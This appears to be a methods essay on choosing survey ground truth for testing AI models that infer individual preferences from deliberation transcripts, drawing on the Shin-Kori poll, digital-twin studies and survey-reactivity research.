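A model can score above the ceiling if it detects something temporary that affects both what a person says and how they answer the survey. Ben might arrive annoyed about the blocked van, complain about it all evening, and then mark a lower number than usual. If half of the error variance in the example above came from moods like this, a model that detected both the mood and the lasting attitude could reach √(7.38/9), or about 0.91.

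Zaller and Feldman's interviews suggest that this is realistic. People answered a question and then said what had gone through their minds as they answered. These thoughts correlated at about 0.70 with the answers, although many people's thoughts and answers were different a month later. Some people may have been justifying their answers after the fact, and remarks they made before answering correlated with the answers at only about 0.40. Zaller and Feldman attribute much of that difference to errors in recording the answers. A score above the ceiling is legitimate if the aim is to predict what Ben will put on the form that evening, but it does not show knowledge of what he generally wants.

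### Dividing by people's own consistency

Research on "digital twins", language models that imitate particular people, often compares a model's accuracy with how consistently those people answer the same questions twice. The best-known figure comes from the original version of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), which reported that twins reproduced people's answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), which simulates how Canadians judge their country's AI strategy, still cited this figure in November 2026.

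The current version of Park and colleagues' paper emphasizes raw accuracy more. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 a two-hour interview and survey answers from each of 1,052 Americans, then asked it to predict each person's answers to questions it had not seen. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, built digital twins of 2,058 people from their answers to hundreds of questions and tested the twins on 88 others. They scored answers to yes-or-no questions as right or wrong and gave numerical answers partial credit for being close.

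| | Park and colleagues | Toubia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Twins' accuracy | 72.8% | 71.7% |
| People's own consistency | 79.5% | 81.7% |
| Simple baseline | 59.3% (most common answer) | 59.2% (random guessing) |
| Twins' accuracy ÷ consistency | 92% | 88% |
| Baseline ÷ consistency | 75% | 72% |
| Share of the gap between baseline and consistency that twins close | 67% | 56% |

The retest is worth reporting because people don't reproduce all of their own answers, and without it a reader might attribute all of the twins' errors to poor modelling. But the ratio makes weak predictions look good, since even random guessing is 72 per cent as accurate as the people themselves. When Park and colleagues gave the model only demographic details, it scored 60.4 per cent, barely better than always choosing the most common answer, yet the normalised figure was 0.77. The share of the gap closed,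 about 5 per cent in that case, is a fairer summary.

A model can also match people's answers more often than they match their own. Someone's second answer contains a fresh error, which a model that predicts from their lasting attitude would not add. In the yes-or-no example where everyone makes an error 13 per cent of the time, people match themselves 77 per cent of the time and a perfect model matches them 87 per cent of the time, a ratio of 1.13. A model with a ratio of 1 may therefore still have room to improve.

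Park and colleagues' results depend a lot on the method used to adjust for inconsistency in people's own answers. On ordered answer scales, the twins' answers correlated with people's answers at 0.64, and people's two sets of answers correlated with each other at 0.76. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.84, but Spearman's correction, which the paper also reports, gives 0.74. On personality traits, the raw correlation was 0.86 and the retest correlation was 0.95. Dividing these gives 0.91, but the normalised score was 1.00, presumably because the researchers divided person by person before averaging, so a few inconsistent people could have pulled the average up. Spearman's correction gives 0.88.

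The ratio also depends on the time between the first survey and the retest. On 108 of 131 questions, people in this study were more consistent over two weeks than an earlier estimate from surveys two years apart would suggest. With a two-year retest, the same predictions would probably have had a higher ratio.

A model can also score well on accuracy but fail to tell people apart. In one comparison of decision-making styles, *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that digital twins had similar average scores to the people they imitated but varied less from one another than those people did. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) therefore measures the correlation across people on each item separately from accuracy. A test on the street meeting also needs both measures, because a model that predicts answers near the middle for everyone could be fairly accurate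 without distinguishing Ben from Chen.

Such a test also needs its own estimate of reliability. The usual pre-survey and post-survey can't provide one, because the discussion between them may change people's minds. Researchers could repeat an item within the pre-survey, as Jenke and King did, though residents might remember a plain question about their own street. Repeating an item would tend to overestimate reliability, since a mood that lasts all evening would affect both answers. Surveying a control group twice, weeks apart, would tend to underestimate it, since some people will really have changed their minds. Together, the two estimates would give a plausible range for the ceiling.

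## Which moment counts as the person's preference

Ben rated the street closure 2 before the meeting and 5 after it. Even if a retest showed that he reports his views almost perfectly each time, a researcher would have to decide which rating a model should infer. A model that infers 6 is off by 4 if the target is the first rating, but only by 1 if it is the second. The choice of target depends on how the inference will be used, not on anything about Ben.

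### Five possible targets

A researcher could ask a model to infer any of these:

- The starting view, which a person brought to the table. The pre-survey measures it.
- The view after discussion, which they hold once they have heard everyone else. The post-survey measures it.
- The change between those two answers, which is +3 for Ben.
- The view at a given turn, such as Ana's 4 just after the question about ambulances.
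- The later view, which they hold some weeks on. Measuring it takes a follow-up survey.

A mediator opening the meeting needs to know people's starting views. It has to know that Ben starts at 2 to make sure the group hears his objection early. Knowing that he will end at 5 doesn't help at that stage, and the mediator may contribute to that change, since opinions also shifted in groups that used the Habermas Machine. An assistant deciding halfway through whether to call a vote needs to know people's views at that turn.

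The post-survey is the right one for checking whether an agreement suits its parties. If the residents agree at nine o'clock to a closure, it should measure whether Ben can accept the closure given what he knows then. For an agreement meant to last years, a survey some weeks later is a better check, because people who regret the deal will have had time to notice.

The choice of target also determines how much of the transcript the model should see. A mediator opening a meeting has heard at most a few minutes of talk, so a test of how well a model can judge views at that stage should stop the transcript there. Inferring Ben's starting view from the whole evening's transcript is easier because the model has more of his words, but also harder because he spoke many of them after he had begun to shift.

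A study of persuasion needs the change in preference, which is the hardest of the five to measure. Suppose each answer contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, as in the earlier reliability example, and people's real changes over a meeting have a standard deviation of 1.5. Subtracting one answer from the other combines both errors, so the difference has an error variance of 2 × 1.8² = 6.48, while the real changes have a variance of 1.5² = 2.25. The reliability of the difference is therefore 2.25/(2.25 + 6.48), or about 0.26. Even perfect predictions of the real changes would correlate with the measured changes at only about 0.51. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* (Esterling, Fung and Lee, 2019) defines persuasion as a change in the systematic part of a person's preference. That is the right quantity to study, but it can't be determined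 from Ben's two answers alone.

Later views are expensive to collect, and events outside the meeting can alter them, so a follow-up needs a control group. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* describes a follow-up that ran for about a year after a deliberation on five national issues. Deliberators differed from controls in how they intended to vote and how they voted, which the paper attributes to greater political engagement. This is good evidence that the event had lasting effects, but weaker evidence that deliberators' answers on the five issues stayed as they were in the post-survey, because someone can become more engaged and still drift back to an old opinion.

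### Considered opinion

The case for the post-survey comes mainly from James Fishkin. In a 1995 passage quoted in *Is Deliberation Neutral?* (Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger, 2010), he describes the deliberative poll as an attempt to capture the views people would reach with more opportunity to think, which he calls considered opinion.

In Ben's case, the argument is that his 5 reflects things he did not know when he wrote 2, perhaps that vans could still reach his shop until ten in the morning. Most people accept this reasoning in medicine. They give more weight to a patient's choice of treatment after the doctor has explained the side effects, and they don't consider the uninformed choice more authentic.

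The argument depends on the quality of the discussion. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, which defends deliberative polling, accepts that researchers must keep questioning the claim that participants form their opinions under "good conditions". A residents' meeting chaired by a neighbour may have none of a deliberative poll's safeguards, in which case the post-survey records a later opinion but not necessarily a better one.

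Conformity is the most common objection. *Deliberative Distortions* considers three forms of it in small groups: homogenization, in which members' views become more alike; polarization, in which a group moves further in the direction it already leaned; and domination, in which the more advantaged members pull the others towards their own views. A confidential form spares Ben from having to disagree aloud, but it does not undo the effect of two hours among people who nearly all lean the same way. According to the same paper, making a collective decision may alter a discussion's effects, and a street meeting usually has to make one. But convergence alone is poor evidence of conformity, since people who learn the same facts may also come to agree. In the Meta forums, opinions converged slightly even among the controls, who had no discussion.

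The process itself might also steer people, even if no one intends it to. Gastil and colleagues collected 65 survey statements on which participants' average answer changed significantly in American, British, Australian and Danish deliberative polls. They coded the values each statement expressed and found that opinion tended to move in cosmopolitan, egalitarian and collectivist directions. One explanation they offer is priming, since repeated prompts to think about the common good may make collective solutions come to mind more easily. However, the clearest shifts were on statements of fact, where learning is at least as plausible an explanation. They also had no data on statements where the average answer did not change significantly, so they could not tell how often deliberation has this effect.

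Gastil and colleagues also report a blunter criticism, that people at these events may temporarily depart from their underlying values. Fatigue could also distort their answers, since someone filling in a long questionnaire at the end of a three-day session may circle whatever is quickest. A follow-up survey would help with both problems, because tiredness and the mood of the event should fade faster than what people have learned.

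### The view people arrive with

The pre-survey has the advantage that participants answer it before anyone at the meeting can influence them. This matters a great deal when the AI being tested takes part in the discussion. Suppose a mediator wrongly infers that Ben can live with the closure, and it summarises the rest of the discussion as though he had agreed. Ben may give up and write 5 on the post-survey. The mediator's inference would then be scored as correct against the post-survey, but as wrong against the pre-survey, where Ben wrote 2 before he arrived.

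A starting view is also worth knowing even when it is badly informed. If Ben opposes the closure because he wrongly believes it would ban deliveries, the mediator needs to discover that mistake, which it can do only if it first recognises that he is opposed.

The objection is that a person may not have much of a view to measure. Chen's 6 on parking permits did not reflect an existing opinion, and a pre-survey on an unfamiliar topic may collect many answers like it. Researchers can reduce the problem by offering an "undecided" option, but they then have to accept "undecided" as a correct answer about a person rather than drop everyone who chose it. A large South Korean poll shows how much difference that makes.

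### The Shin-Kori poll

In 2017 the South Korean government asked a citizen panel whether to finish two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. According to Participedia, 478 people attended an orientation in September and received a 70-page sourcebook by post, with chapters by the main stakeholders on each side. The process ended with a three-day session in October, and 471 people completed it.

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) report that, among panel members who chose a side, 57.0 per cent favoured resuming construction before receiving any information, 59.3 per cent after the presentations and study materials, and 59.2 per cent after the three-day session. These figures alone could suggest that the three days of discussion had no effect.

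*신고리 원전 공론조사 데이터 분석을 통한 기술 시민권 탐색* (김, 김 and colleagues, 2018), a Korean-language analysis of the survey records, compared each person's first answer with their last.

| First answer | Finally halt | Finally resume | Finally undecided or don't know | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 108 | 23 | 6 | 137 |
| Resume | 10 | 161 | 2 | 173 |
| Undecided | 64 | 63 | 5 | 132 |
| Don't know | 9 | 18 | 2 | 29 |
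| Total | 191 | 265 | 15 | 471 |

Among people who took a side, the share in favour of resuming rose from 55.8 to 58.1 per cent in these counts. The published percentages are slightly higher, presumably because the committee weighted them. Yet 197 people, or 41.8 per cent of the panel, gave a different answer at the end. Of these, 154 started without a side and then took one, and 33 switched sides.

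The total stayed nearly the same because the movements largely cancelled out. People who had started without a side divided 81 to 73 in favour of resuming, while 23 people switched to resuming and 10 switched away from it. The percentage also leaves out undecided people, so it doesn't show how many of them chose a side. Kim, Lee and Ngumo (2019), in *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation*, count about 130 undecided people before the three-day session and about 13 afterwards. Roughly a quarter of the panel therefore made up their minds during those three days, while the headline share moved by a tenth of a point.

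The same results can also look like a large shift. In *신고리 5·6호기 공론화위원회 위원장 발표문*, the committee's chair, 김 (2017), told the public that the lead for resuming had grown with each survey. In the raw counts it roughly doubled, from 36 people to 74. Most of that growth came from the people who switched sides, because each switch changed the lead by two.

The table shows that the choice between pre-survey and post-survey matters mainly for people who began without a side. Of the 310 people who had a side at the start, 269 (87 per cent) ended on it, so either survey would have served as ground truth for most of them. Of the 161 who began without one, 154 were no longer undecided at the end, so a model that correctly inferred "undecided" at the start would be wrong about them by then.

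Some people who changed their minds had good reasons. One panel member, whom 김 and colleagues quote from the committee's website, went to the orientation thinking that nuclear plants were bad and that stopping construction would be better. After three weeks of study and the discussions, this person had learned that stopping would make air pollution considerably worse. The later view is a considered opinion in Fishkin's sense, but the first answer was also sincere.

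김 and colleagues are less sure about the process as a whole. The committee chose a panel that matched the balance of opinion in the population, so supporters of resuming outnumbered opponents from the first day and had more chances to spread their arguments. The researchers suggest recruiting equal numbers from each side and reweighting the results at the end. They also found that 14 of the 23 people who switched from halting to resuming were in their twenties or thirties, although these age groups made up less than a third of the panel. Half of the 14 said they worried about the reliability of the electricity supply. The surveys did not collect enough information to show whether they had learned something or had gone along with the majority.

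None of this would be visible without the linked records. If "undecided" and "don't know" count as one answer, the totals in the bottom row and right-hand column are consistent with as few as 146 people changing their answer or as many as all 471. The actual number was 195. A model could therefore predict the final totals exactly and still be wrong about most of the panel. Scoring it person by person requires each person's final answer, which even a detailed file of first answers does not contain.

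Researchers may not be able to get these records. Jang and colleagues say the committee released individual records only for the first survey, but 김 and colleagues say they built their file from published data for all four. Either access has changed since 2018 or the later team missed something, and anyone planning to use Shin-Kori as a test would need to find out which.

### Agents built from the Shin-Kori respondents

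Jang and colleagues tested whether language models could reproduce how the panel's opinions changed. Using records from the first survey, they built 498 agents for each of six models, giving each agent the age, sex, province, occupation and party of a real respondent. The agents answered the survey, read short summaries of both sides' arguments, answered again, and then debated in groups of six for three rounds. The table shows the percentage who favoured resuming construction, among those who chose a side.

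| | Before information | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 |

All six models ended with a majority for halting, the opposite of the real result. Every model correctly stated which way the real panel had gone when the researchers asked it directly, so lack of knowledge does not explain the failure.

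Qwen's row shows why the choice of target matters. After the information stage, its agents were within about 2 points of the panel, which looks excellent if the target is the view at that moment. But the agents had dropped almost 28 points while the panel rose by 2, so they did very badly if the target is the change in view.

The agents also had little influence on each other's changes of mind. Jang and colleagues ran the same agents as "sealed monologues", in which each agent saw only its own earlier turns, and the final shares differed from those in the debates by at most 9 percentage points. In a separate test, they gave agents an argument against their current position and varied its supposed source. With no source, 75 per cent of GPT-6-sol's agents switched sides, compared with 18 per cent when the same words were labelled as another participant's and 93 per cent when they were labelled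 as the agent's own previous turn.

Telling agents their respondent's real first answer brought the final shares closer to the panel's, but mostly because the agents adopted whichever side they were told. The same problem can affect any test that gives a model the pre-survey and scores it against the post-survey. Copying the first answer, which requires no understanding of the discussion, would have been right for 87 per cent of the real panel members who started with a side.

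The experiment tested whether a model can predict how a public will deliberate. The agents had five facts about each respondent and none of the respondent's words, and three rounds of debate are a poor substitute for three days with experts and moderators. A model that fails at this prediction might still be able to work out Ben's position from a transcript, so the results don't show that models are bad at inferring what people think.

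### Surveying people midway

Pre- and post-surveys alone cannot show when someone's view changed or what changed it. An experiment inside a deliberative poll in New Haven, Connecticut, showed more by adding a survey in the middle. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* cites it among experiments that separate the parts of a deliberative poll. The original paper is *Disaggregating Deliberation’s Effects* (2010), and J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States* summarises the design and results.

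The 133 participants discussed two local issues: whether to expand the airport, and whether towns should share the property tax revenue from new commercial developments. The airport issue was familiar, as the region's most popular newspaper had run 74 articles on it in the preceding year and had mentioned revenue sharing only seven times. The researchers randomly assigned which issue each group discussed first. They surveyed everyone by telephone beforehand, again after the first session, and again at the end.

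At the midpoint, everyone had accepted the invitation, received briefing materials on both issues and chatted with other participants, but only half had formally discussed revenue sharing. Those people's views on it had shifted dramatically, while the others' views had not changed. This suggests that the formal discussion caused most of the shift, rather than the reading or informal conversation. The effect was smaller on the airport issue, probably because people had already heard the arguments.

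Each session combined small-group discussion with questions to experts, so the design cannot separate their effects. It also identifies only the average effect across randomly assigned groups, not the effect on any one participant. Someone who moved 4 points between the telephone interview and the midpoint might have moved 1 point anyway.

Still, the result helps decide which survey to trust. When people have hardly encountered a topic, their views may change a lot in a single morning, so a pre-survey is likely to go out of date sooner than it would on a familiar topic. J-PAL also reports that deliberation made participants more likely to have ordered, consistent preferences, especially on revenue sharing. In the street example, someone who most wants a permanent closure would then rank a weekend closure above leaving the street open, instead of putting the compromise last. This gives some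 support to Fishkin's view that deliberation helps people form preferences as well as change them.

A researcher could use the midpoint survey to test whether a model can follow a conversation as it develops. The model would read the transcript up to the break and infer each person's view at that moment, and the participants' answers from the break would be the ground truth. Without such a survey, a model that places Ben's change of mind in the wrong half of the evening would score the same as one that places it correctly.

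### When the scale changes its meaning

Comparing two answers assumes that the person used the scale the same way both times. Ana's rating went from 9 to 8. Suppose that before the meeting she took "strongly favour" to mean liking the idea a lot. At the meeting she met a neighbour who had spent two years campaigning for the closure, and afterwards she took a 10 to mean that level of commitment. Her support could have grown while her rating fell. Researchers call this kind of change in a person's standard for the scale "response shift".

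One way to detect this shift in scale use is to add a retrospective question to the post-survey, often called a "then" question: "Thinking back, how strongly did you support the closure before tonight?" If Ana answers 6, she has now rated both her past and present views on her new scale. The difference between that 6 and her current rating of 8 suggests that her support rose by 2 points. The difference between her original 9 and the retrospective 6 suggests that she now rates the same level of support 3 points lower. Combined, these two changes produce the 1-point fall, from 9 to 8, between the ordinary surveys.

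This works only if Ana remembers her earlier view accurately. She might assume that she has always thought what she thinks now, or she might exaggerate the change because she expects a long meeting to have made some difference.

Evidence from two Finnish mini-publics, small groups of citizens who met to deliberate on a public issue, suggests that people are poor at noticing changes in their own views. The 2006 event, on nuclear power, had 135 participants, and the 2012 event, on immigration, had 207. Participants answered the same policy questions before and after deliberating, and researchers compared these answers with how far participants agreed that their position had changed. In each event, a little over a fifth agreed that it had.

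People had some awareness of switching sides. In the nuclear event, those who said their views had changed had switched sides on an average of 2.75 of eight questions, compared with 1.81 for those who said their views had not. But the correlation between reported change and the number of switches was weak, at 0.19 for nuclear power and 0.24 for immigration. People who had moved towards a more extreme version of their existing view were, if anything, more likely to say that they had not changed. The correlation between such moves and reported change was −0.32 for nuclear power and −0.20 for immigration.

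Some of this apparent unawareness may come from the measures. Another comparison counted moves in favour as positive and moves against as negative. Someone who knew they had moved a long way against nuclear power would lower that correlation, so its weakness is little evidence of whether people were aware of changing. People who became more extreme might also reasonably say their "position" had not changed, since they were still on the same side. And the recorded changes contain random error, which would weaken the correlations even if everyone knew exactly how they had moved.

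Even so, the results make it hard to justify replacing the pre-survey with a question about the past. If Ben says afterwards that he used to oppose the closure and now accepts it, he is probably remembering a real switch, but if Ana says that she has not changed, her two ratings are still better evidence than her memory. A researcher who suspects response shift can also ask residents to rate a fixed description, such as one of a woman who supports the closure but would not attend a meeting about it. If Ana places that woman at 8 before the meeting and 5 after it, the researcher can tell that Ana is using the scale differently without relying on her memory.

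## How being surveyed changes what people say and think

Asking Ana what she thinks of the street closure may also change what she thinks of it. She might read about traffic schemes afterward, or arrive at the meeting wanting to defend the rating she gave. Survey researchers call any such change reactivity. It can alter both the private answers and the transcript that a model reads.

### How a pre-survey can affect a model's score

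Reactivity can make a model look better or worse than it is, depending on what the pre-survey does to people.

A pre-discussion survey may start participants thinking about the issue. Suppose Ben fills in the form a week before the meeting, and the questions prompt him to look up the rules on deliveries. By the evening of the meeting, his support for the plan has risen from 2 to 4. A model that correctly infers 4 from his opening remarks will be marked as off by 2, because the pre-survey still records his earlier view. Ben's research probably improves the model's score against the post-survey, since people who have thought about a plan tend to express clearer views and answer more consistently. The model would then do worse at a meeting whose members had not been surveyed beforehand.

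Commitment tends to raise the score, as in the earlier example of Ben arguing harder because he had already put a 2 on paper.

People also guess what the researchers hope to find, which is different from wanting to look good. A form with six questions about compromise suggests that the researchers hope to see it. A cooperative resident may then sound more flexible at the meeting than they feel, or report a bigger change of view afterwards than they had. If this affects both the discussion and the post-survey, the model is scored as correct for inferring a view the resident doesn't hold. The model can also be marked down despite reading the discussion correctly, if only the post-survey is affected.

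Residents can also pick up words and options from the survey form. If the pre-survey mentions "a permanent closure with deliveries before ten", Chen may propose exactly that, or announce that he is "about a six". Both make the model's job easier. Deliberative polls have this overlap by design. *DeliberationBench* explains that participants discuss in small groups the same proposals they rate in the survey. Those transcripts will probably be easier for a model than transcripts of a residents' meeting where people use their own terms.

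Finally, people may remember their first answer when they fill in the second form. Suppose Ben's support has risen from 2 to 5, but he remembers his earlier answer and writes 3 to avoid seeming fickle. A model that correctly infers 5 is off by 2, while a rule that copies his pre-survey answer is off by 1. Scoring against the second survey can therefore rank a baseline that ignores the conversation above a model that correctly detects a change of mind.

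### The Solomon four-group design

The psychologist Richard Solomon proposed the classic test for reactivity in 1949. Researchers randomly assign people to one of four groups and survey everybody at the end. The invented figures below are average support for the closure in that final survey.

| | Discussion | No discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-survey | 6.8 | 5.4 |
| No pre-survey | 6.2 | 5.2 |

Discussion raises support by 6.2 − 5.2 = 1.0 point without a pre-survey and by 6.8 − 5.4 = 1.4 points with one. The difference, 0.4, is the sensitisation effect, meaning the extra influence that discussion has on people who have already answered the questions. The pre-survey alone raises support by 5.4 − 5.2 = 0.2 points. A researcher who ran only the conditions in the top row would report that discussion moved people by 1.4 points and could not tell that 0.4 of it depended on the pre-survey.

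Detecting an effect this small requires a large sample. If answers have a standard deviation of 3 points and each group has n members, the standard error of the sensitisation effect is 3√(4/n), or 6/√n. An 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 points at the usual 5 per cent significance level requires about 1,760 people in each group, or over 7,000 in all. The number needed would be higher in practice, because people in the same discussion influence one another.

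The design has a more basic limit for testing a model on individuals, because it measures only the pre-survey's average effect. Each person can attend a given meeting only once, either with or without a pre-survey, so the effect on that person can't be observed. If the pre-survey makes Ben 2 points more hostile and Ana 2 points more supportive, the average effect is zero, even though both now say different things. People who skip the pre-survey also have no starting rating, so nobody can check an inference about where they began or work out how far they moved.

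In a modified version that is more useful here, researchers could give the pre-survey to half of the discussion groups, give everyone the post-survey, and compare the model's scores in the two halves. If its inferences correlate with the post-survey answers at 0.60 in the half that took the pre-survey and at 0.50 in the other, the pre-survey probably made people's preferences easier to infer. Detecting a difference of that size with 80 per cent power requires about 760 people in each half, again before allowing for group members' influence on one another.

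### Evidence from survey experiments

Most of the direct evidence comes from questionnaires that involve no conversation. Political scientists often test whether a piece of information changes opinions, and many have avoided asking for the opinion beforehand in case doing so changed the result. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) reports six studies that tested this concern. Designs that measured opinion more than once tended to give the same results as designs that measured it only at the end, but with much greater precision.

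*Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025), a larger replication, found smaller experimental effects when people were asked the same question more than once. In the study, 13,163 Americans from three survey panels each took part in six short experiments. Each person was asked the question only once, at the end, in two randomly chosen experiments, and repeatedly in the other four. In one experiment, some people learned that foreign aid takes up about 1 per cent of the federal budget. On one panel, this raised support for aid by 0.111 on a scale from 0 to 1 among people who answered only once, but by 0.068 among those who had already given an opinion. Effects were smaller with repeated questions in 16 of the 18 comparisons (six experiments on three panels), with a pooled estimated reduction of 20 per cent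 (95 per cent confidence interval 11.5 to 28.5 per cent).

This is the opposite of the invented Solomon example, where the pre-survey made discussion more influential. If this effect carried over to the street meeting, a shift of 1.0 point would shrink to 0.8. We can't tell from the answers alone whether people really moved less or only reported moving less, and the post-survey would still be accurate only if they really moved less.

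One result suggests that memory may play a part. In the three experiments where participants were asked whether their answer had changed, the reduction was about 54 per cent among those who answered correctly and only 2 per cent among the rest. Jordan and colleagues warn against relying on this comparison, because receiving the information affected who could answer correctly, so the two groups are not alike. Most people also do not seem to keep close track of changes in their views. Of those whose answers changed, 39 per cent noticed and got the direction right, while half said that their view was the same. Awareness of change was similarly poor in the Finnish mini-publics.

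Jordan and colleagues still recommend repeated questions for most experiments, because they roughly halve the standard error of the estimated effect. This makes sense for estimating an average, but it helps much less when scoring a model on Ben's individual answers, because a more precise average doesn't correct an answer he adjusted to match an earlier one. The experiments also used only a paragraph of text and a gap of minutes between questions. Two hours of argument might make Ben forget the number he wrote on a form, or might give him far more reason to defend it.

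A study that looks for reactivity and finds none may be too small to detect it. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, demonstrate this with one of Clifford and colleagues' datasets, in which about 450 people gave their views on spending for "welfare" and for "assistance to the poor", in random order. The usual test found no significant sign that the first question had affected answers to the second differently in the two orders. Liu and Zhang then subtracted 0.20 points, on a three-point scale, from the second answers of everyone who had seen "welfare" first. The test still found no significant effect, although the data now certainly contained one.

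They advise researchers not to let such a test decide the analysis, but to argue for the assumption on its merits and report how large the carryover would have to be to overturn the conclusion. The same advice suits model evaluations. A pre-survey may make people's preferences easier to infer, so if a model beats a baseline by half a point, its developers could state how large that effect would have to be for the lead to disappear.

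### Repeated questions over longer periods

Panel surveys interview the same people repeatedly over months or years, which leaves time for slower effects. Sturgis, Allum and Brunton-Smith (2009), in *Attitudes over time*, propose that an interview prompts people to keep thinking about the questions, discuss them with friends and notice related news, so that their views are firmer by the next interview. They found some support for this, but their analysis did not account for participants dropping out between rounds or for general trends in opinion, either of which could produce a similar pattern.

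People's views can become firmer without changing the average answer. *Panel conditioning and scale reliability* reports a general consensus that earlier interviews have at most a negligible effect on the overall distribution of answers. It uses the British Household Panel Study to test whether asking people political questions makes their later answers more consistent with one another. Such an effect could matter a good deal for a model's score. If a pre-survey raised the reliability of the post-survey from 0.50 to 0.60, the ceiling on a model's correlation with the answers would rise from 0.71 to 0.77, even if average support stayed the same.

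*Panel Conditioning in Difficult Attitudinal Questions* (Binswanger, Schunk and Toepoel, 2013) is more reassuring: on hard questions about attitudes and preferences, experienced respondents and novices did not differ systematically in the preferences they expressed. Novices did say "don't know" significantly more often, and "no opinion" answers also fell a little among the Meta forums' control groups, who had only repeated the survey. Chen might therefore tick "don't know" about parking permits on his first form and circle a 6 on his second. If he formed a view in between, the 6 is better ground truth than the "don't know". If he has only learned how to get through a questionnaire, a model that correctly infers that he has no view will be scored as wrong.

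### Telling repeated questions apart from discussion

*The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment* (Sanders, 2012) used a control group to see how much of a change in views came from the discussion. The experiment brought 348 people from across the European Union together near Brussels for three days in 2009 to discuss immigration and climate change. They answered questions when recruited in April, on arrival in May, at the end of the event, and in August. The 729 people in the control group answered only in April and August. The table gives average scores from 0 to 10, with higher scores for more favourable views of immigrants and for putting climate action ahead of economic growth.

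| | April | Arrival | End of event | August | Controls, April | Controls, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable to immigrants | 5.47 | 5.56 | 5.64 | 5.79 | 5.08 | 5.10 |
| Seriousness of immigration as a problem | 5.35 | 6.12 | 6.57 | 5.97 | 5.60 | 5.61 |
| Climate action over growth | 5.87 | 6.29 | 6.65 | 6.32 | 5.56 | 5.80 |
| Seriousness of climate change as a problem | 7.53 | 7.94 | 8.31 | 8.26 | 7.49 | 7.62 |

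Between April and August, the deliberators' rating of immigration as a problem rose by 0.62 and the controls' by 0.01, so repeating the question cannot explain the rise. On climate action, the deliberators rose by 0.45 and the controls by 0.24, which suggests that about half of that change might have happened anyway, whether from answering twice or from four months of news. (Sanders's own estimate of the event's effect on this item, after adjusting for people's starting positions, politics and other characteristics, is larger, at 0.37.)

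The arrival column is the most useful for choosing ground truth. On all four measures, more than half of the rise between April and the end of the event had already happened when people arrived. An April interview would therefore have been a poor record of the views many of them held on arrival. It is impossible to say how much of the early rise came from the questions, because the controls gave no answers in May, when campaigning for the European elections might have changed their views too.

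The controls also don't fully account for the effects of repeated questioning, because they repeated the survey only once, while the deliberators repeated it three times. Only 729 of the original 1,300 controls answered in August, and they may have been more interested in politics than those who dropped out. Sanders tests five explanations for the deliberators' changes, including knowledge gained and pressure to conform, and finds none of them satisfactory, but does not test repeated questioning.

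Participants may also change their answers to match what they think the hosts want. At an EU-wide deliberative poll funded by the European Community, participants came to view their country's EU membership more favourably, although this was not on the agenda. But the only other EU-wide deliberative poll found no such shift, which makes this explanation less convincing.

*DeliberationBench* compares more closely matched groups, because all 4,088 participants rated policy proposals, talked to a chatbot and rated the proposals again. A randomly chosen quarter talked about travel instead of policy. Average opinion changes were significantly associated with those in earlier deliberative polls only after the policy conversations. Without the travel group, it would also have been easy to conclude that chatbots polarise people. After talking about policy, people's opinions were more spread out than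 before, by about 0.1 points of standard deviation. That increase was significant by itself, but it was not clearly larger than the change in the travel group (p = 0.07).

Everyone who discussed the issues in these two studies had taken a pre-survey first. The studies include the pretested groups in Solomon's design but not the unpretested ones. They can show how discussion affected people who had already answered questions, but not whether answering those questions changed the discussion.

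Some deliberative polls have other comparison groups that help a little. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, the report on the New Haven experiment, mentions that earlier polls either re-interviewed people who had declined to attend or interviewed a fresh random sample near the end. A poll that did both could compare people who answered twice with people who answered once, though those who declined may be unusual in other ways. New Haven itself offers some indirect evidence. By the midpoint, half of the participants had answered questions about revenue sharing but had not yet discussed it, and their average view had not changed. The topic was unfamiliar, so the questions might well have started people thinking about it. But that half had only 64 people, so a small effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

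### Ways to reduce the problem

A gap of several weeks between the pre-survey and the meeting gives people time to forget their answers, but also to change their minds, as the Brussels participants did. A model that correctly infers Ben's view from his opening remarks may then disagree with a rating he no longer holds. People may also drop out during a long gap, and *Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design* points out that the expected gains in precision from repeated measures assume that adding them does not shrink the sample. Spacing the questions out within a single form is easier but does not seem to help much. When Jordan and colleagues varied the distance between questions from nothing to about 20 items, the effects became only very slightly smaller as the distance grew.

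Decoy items hide the purpose of the survey. If only one question in a dozen is about the closure and the rest are about bins, street lighting and the library, residents are less likely to guess what the researchers want or to arrive with a prepared answer. But every decoy takes the place of another question about the closure, and averaging the answers to several such questions is one of the best ways to make an individual's score reliable. Decoys also don't stop residents who already care about the street from remembering what they wrote.

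Changing the wording between surveys makes it harder to copy an old answer, but it can ruin the comparison between one person's two answers. In Jordan and colleagues' nationally representative sample, among people who answered only once, support for spending on "assistance to the poor" was 0.20 higher than for "welfare" on a scale from 0 to 1 (2 points out of 10). If Ben answers one wording before the meeting and the other after it, the wording alone could produce a change of that size. Randomising the order of the wordings corrects the average change across residents, but Ben's own change remains as uncertain as before.

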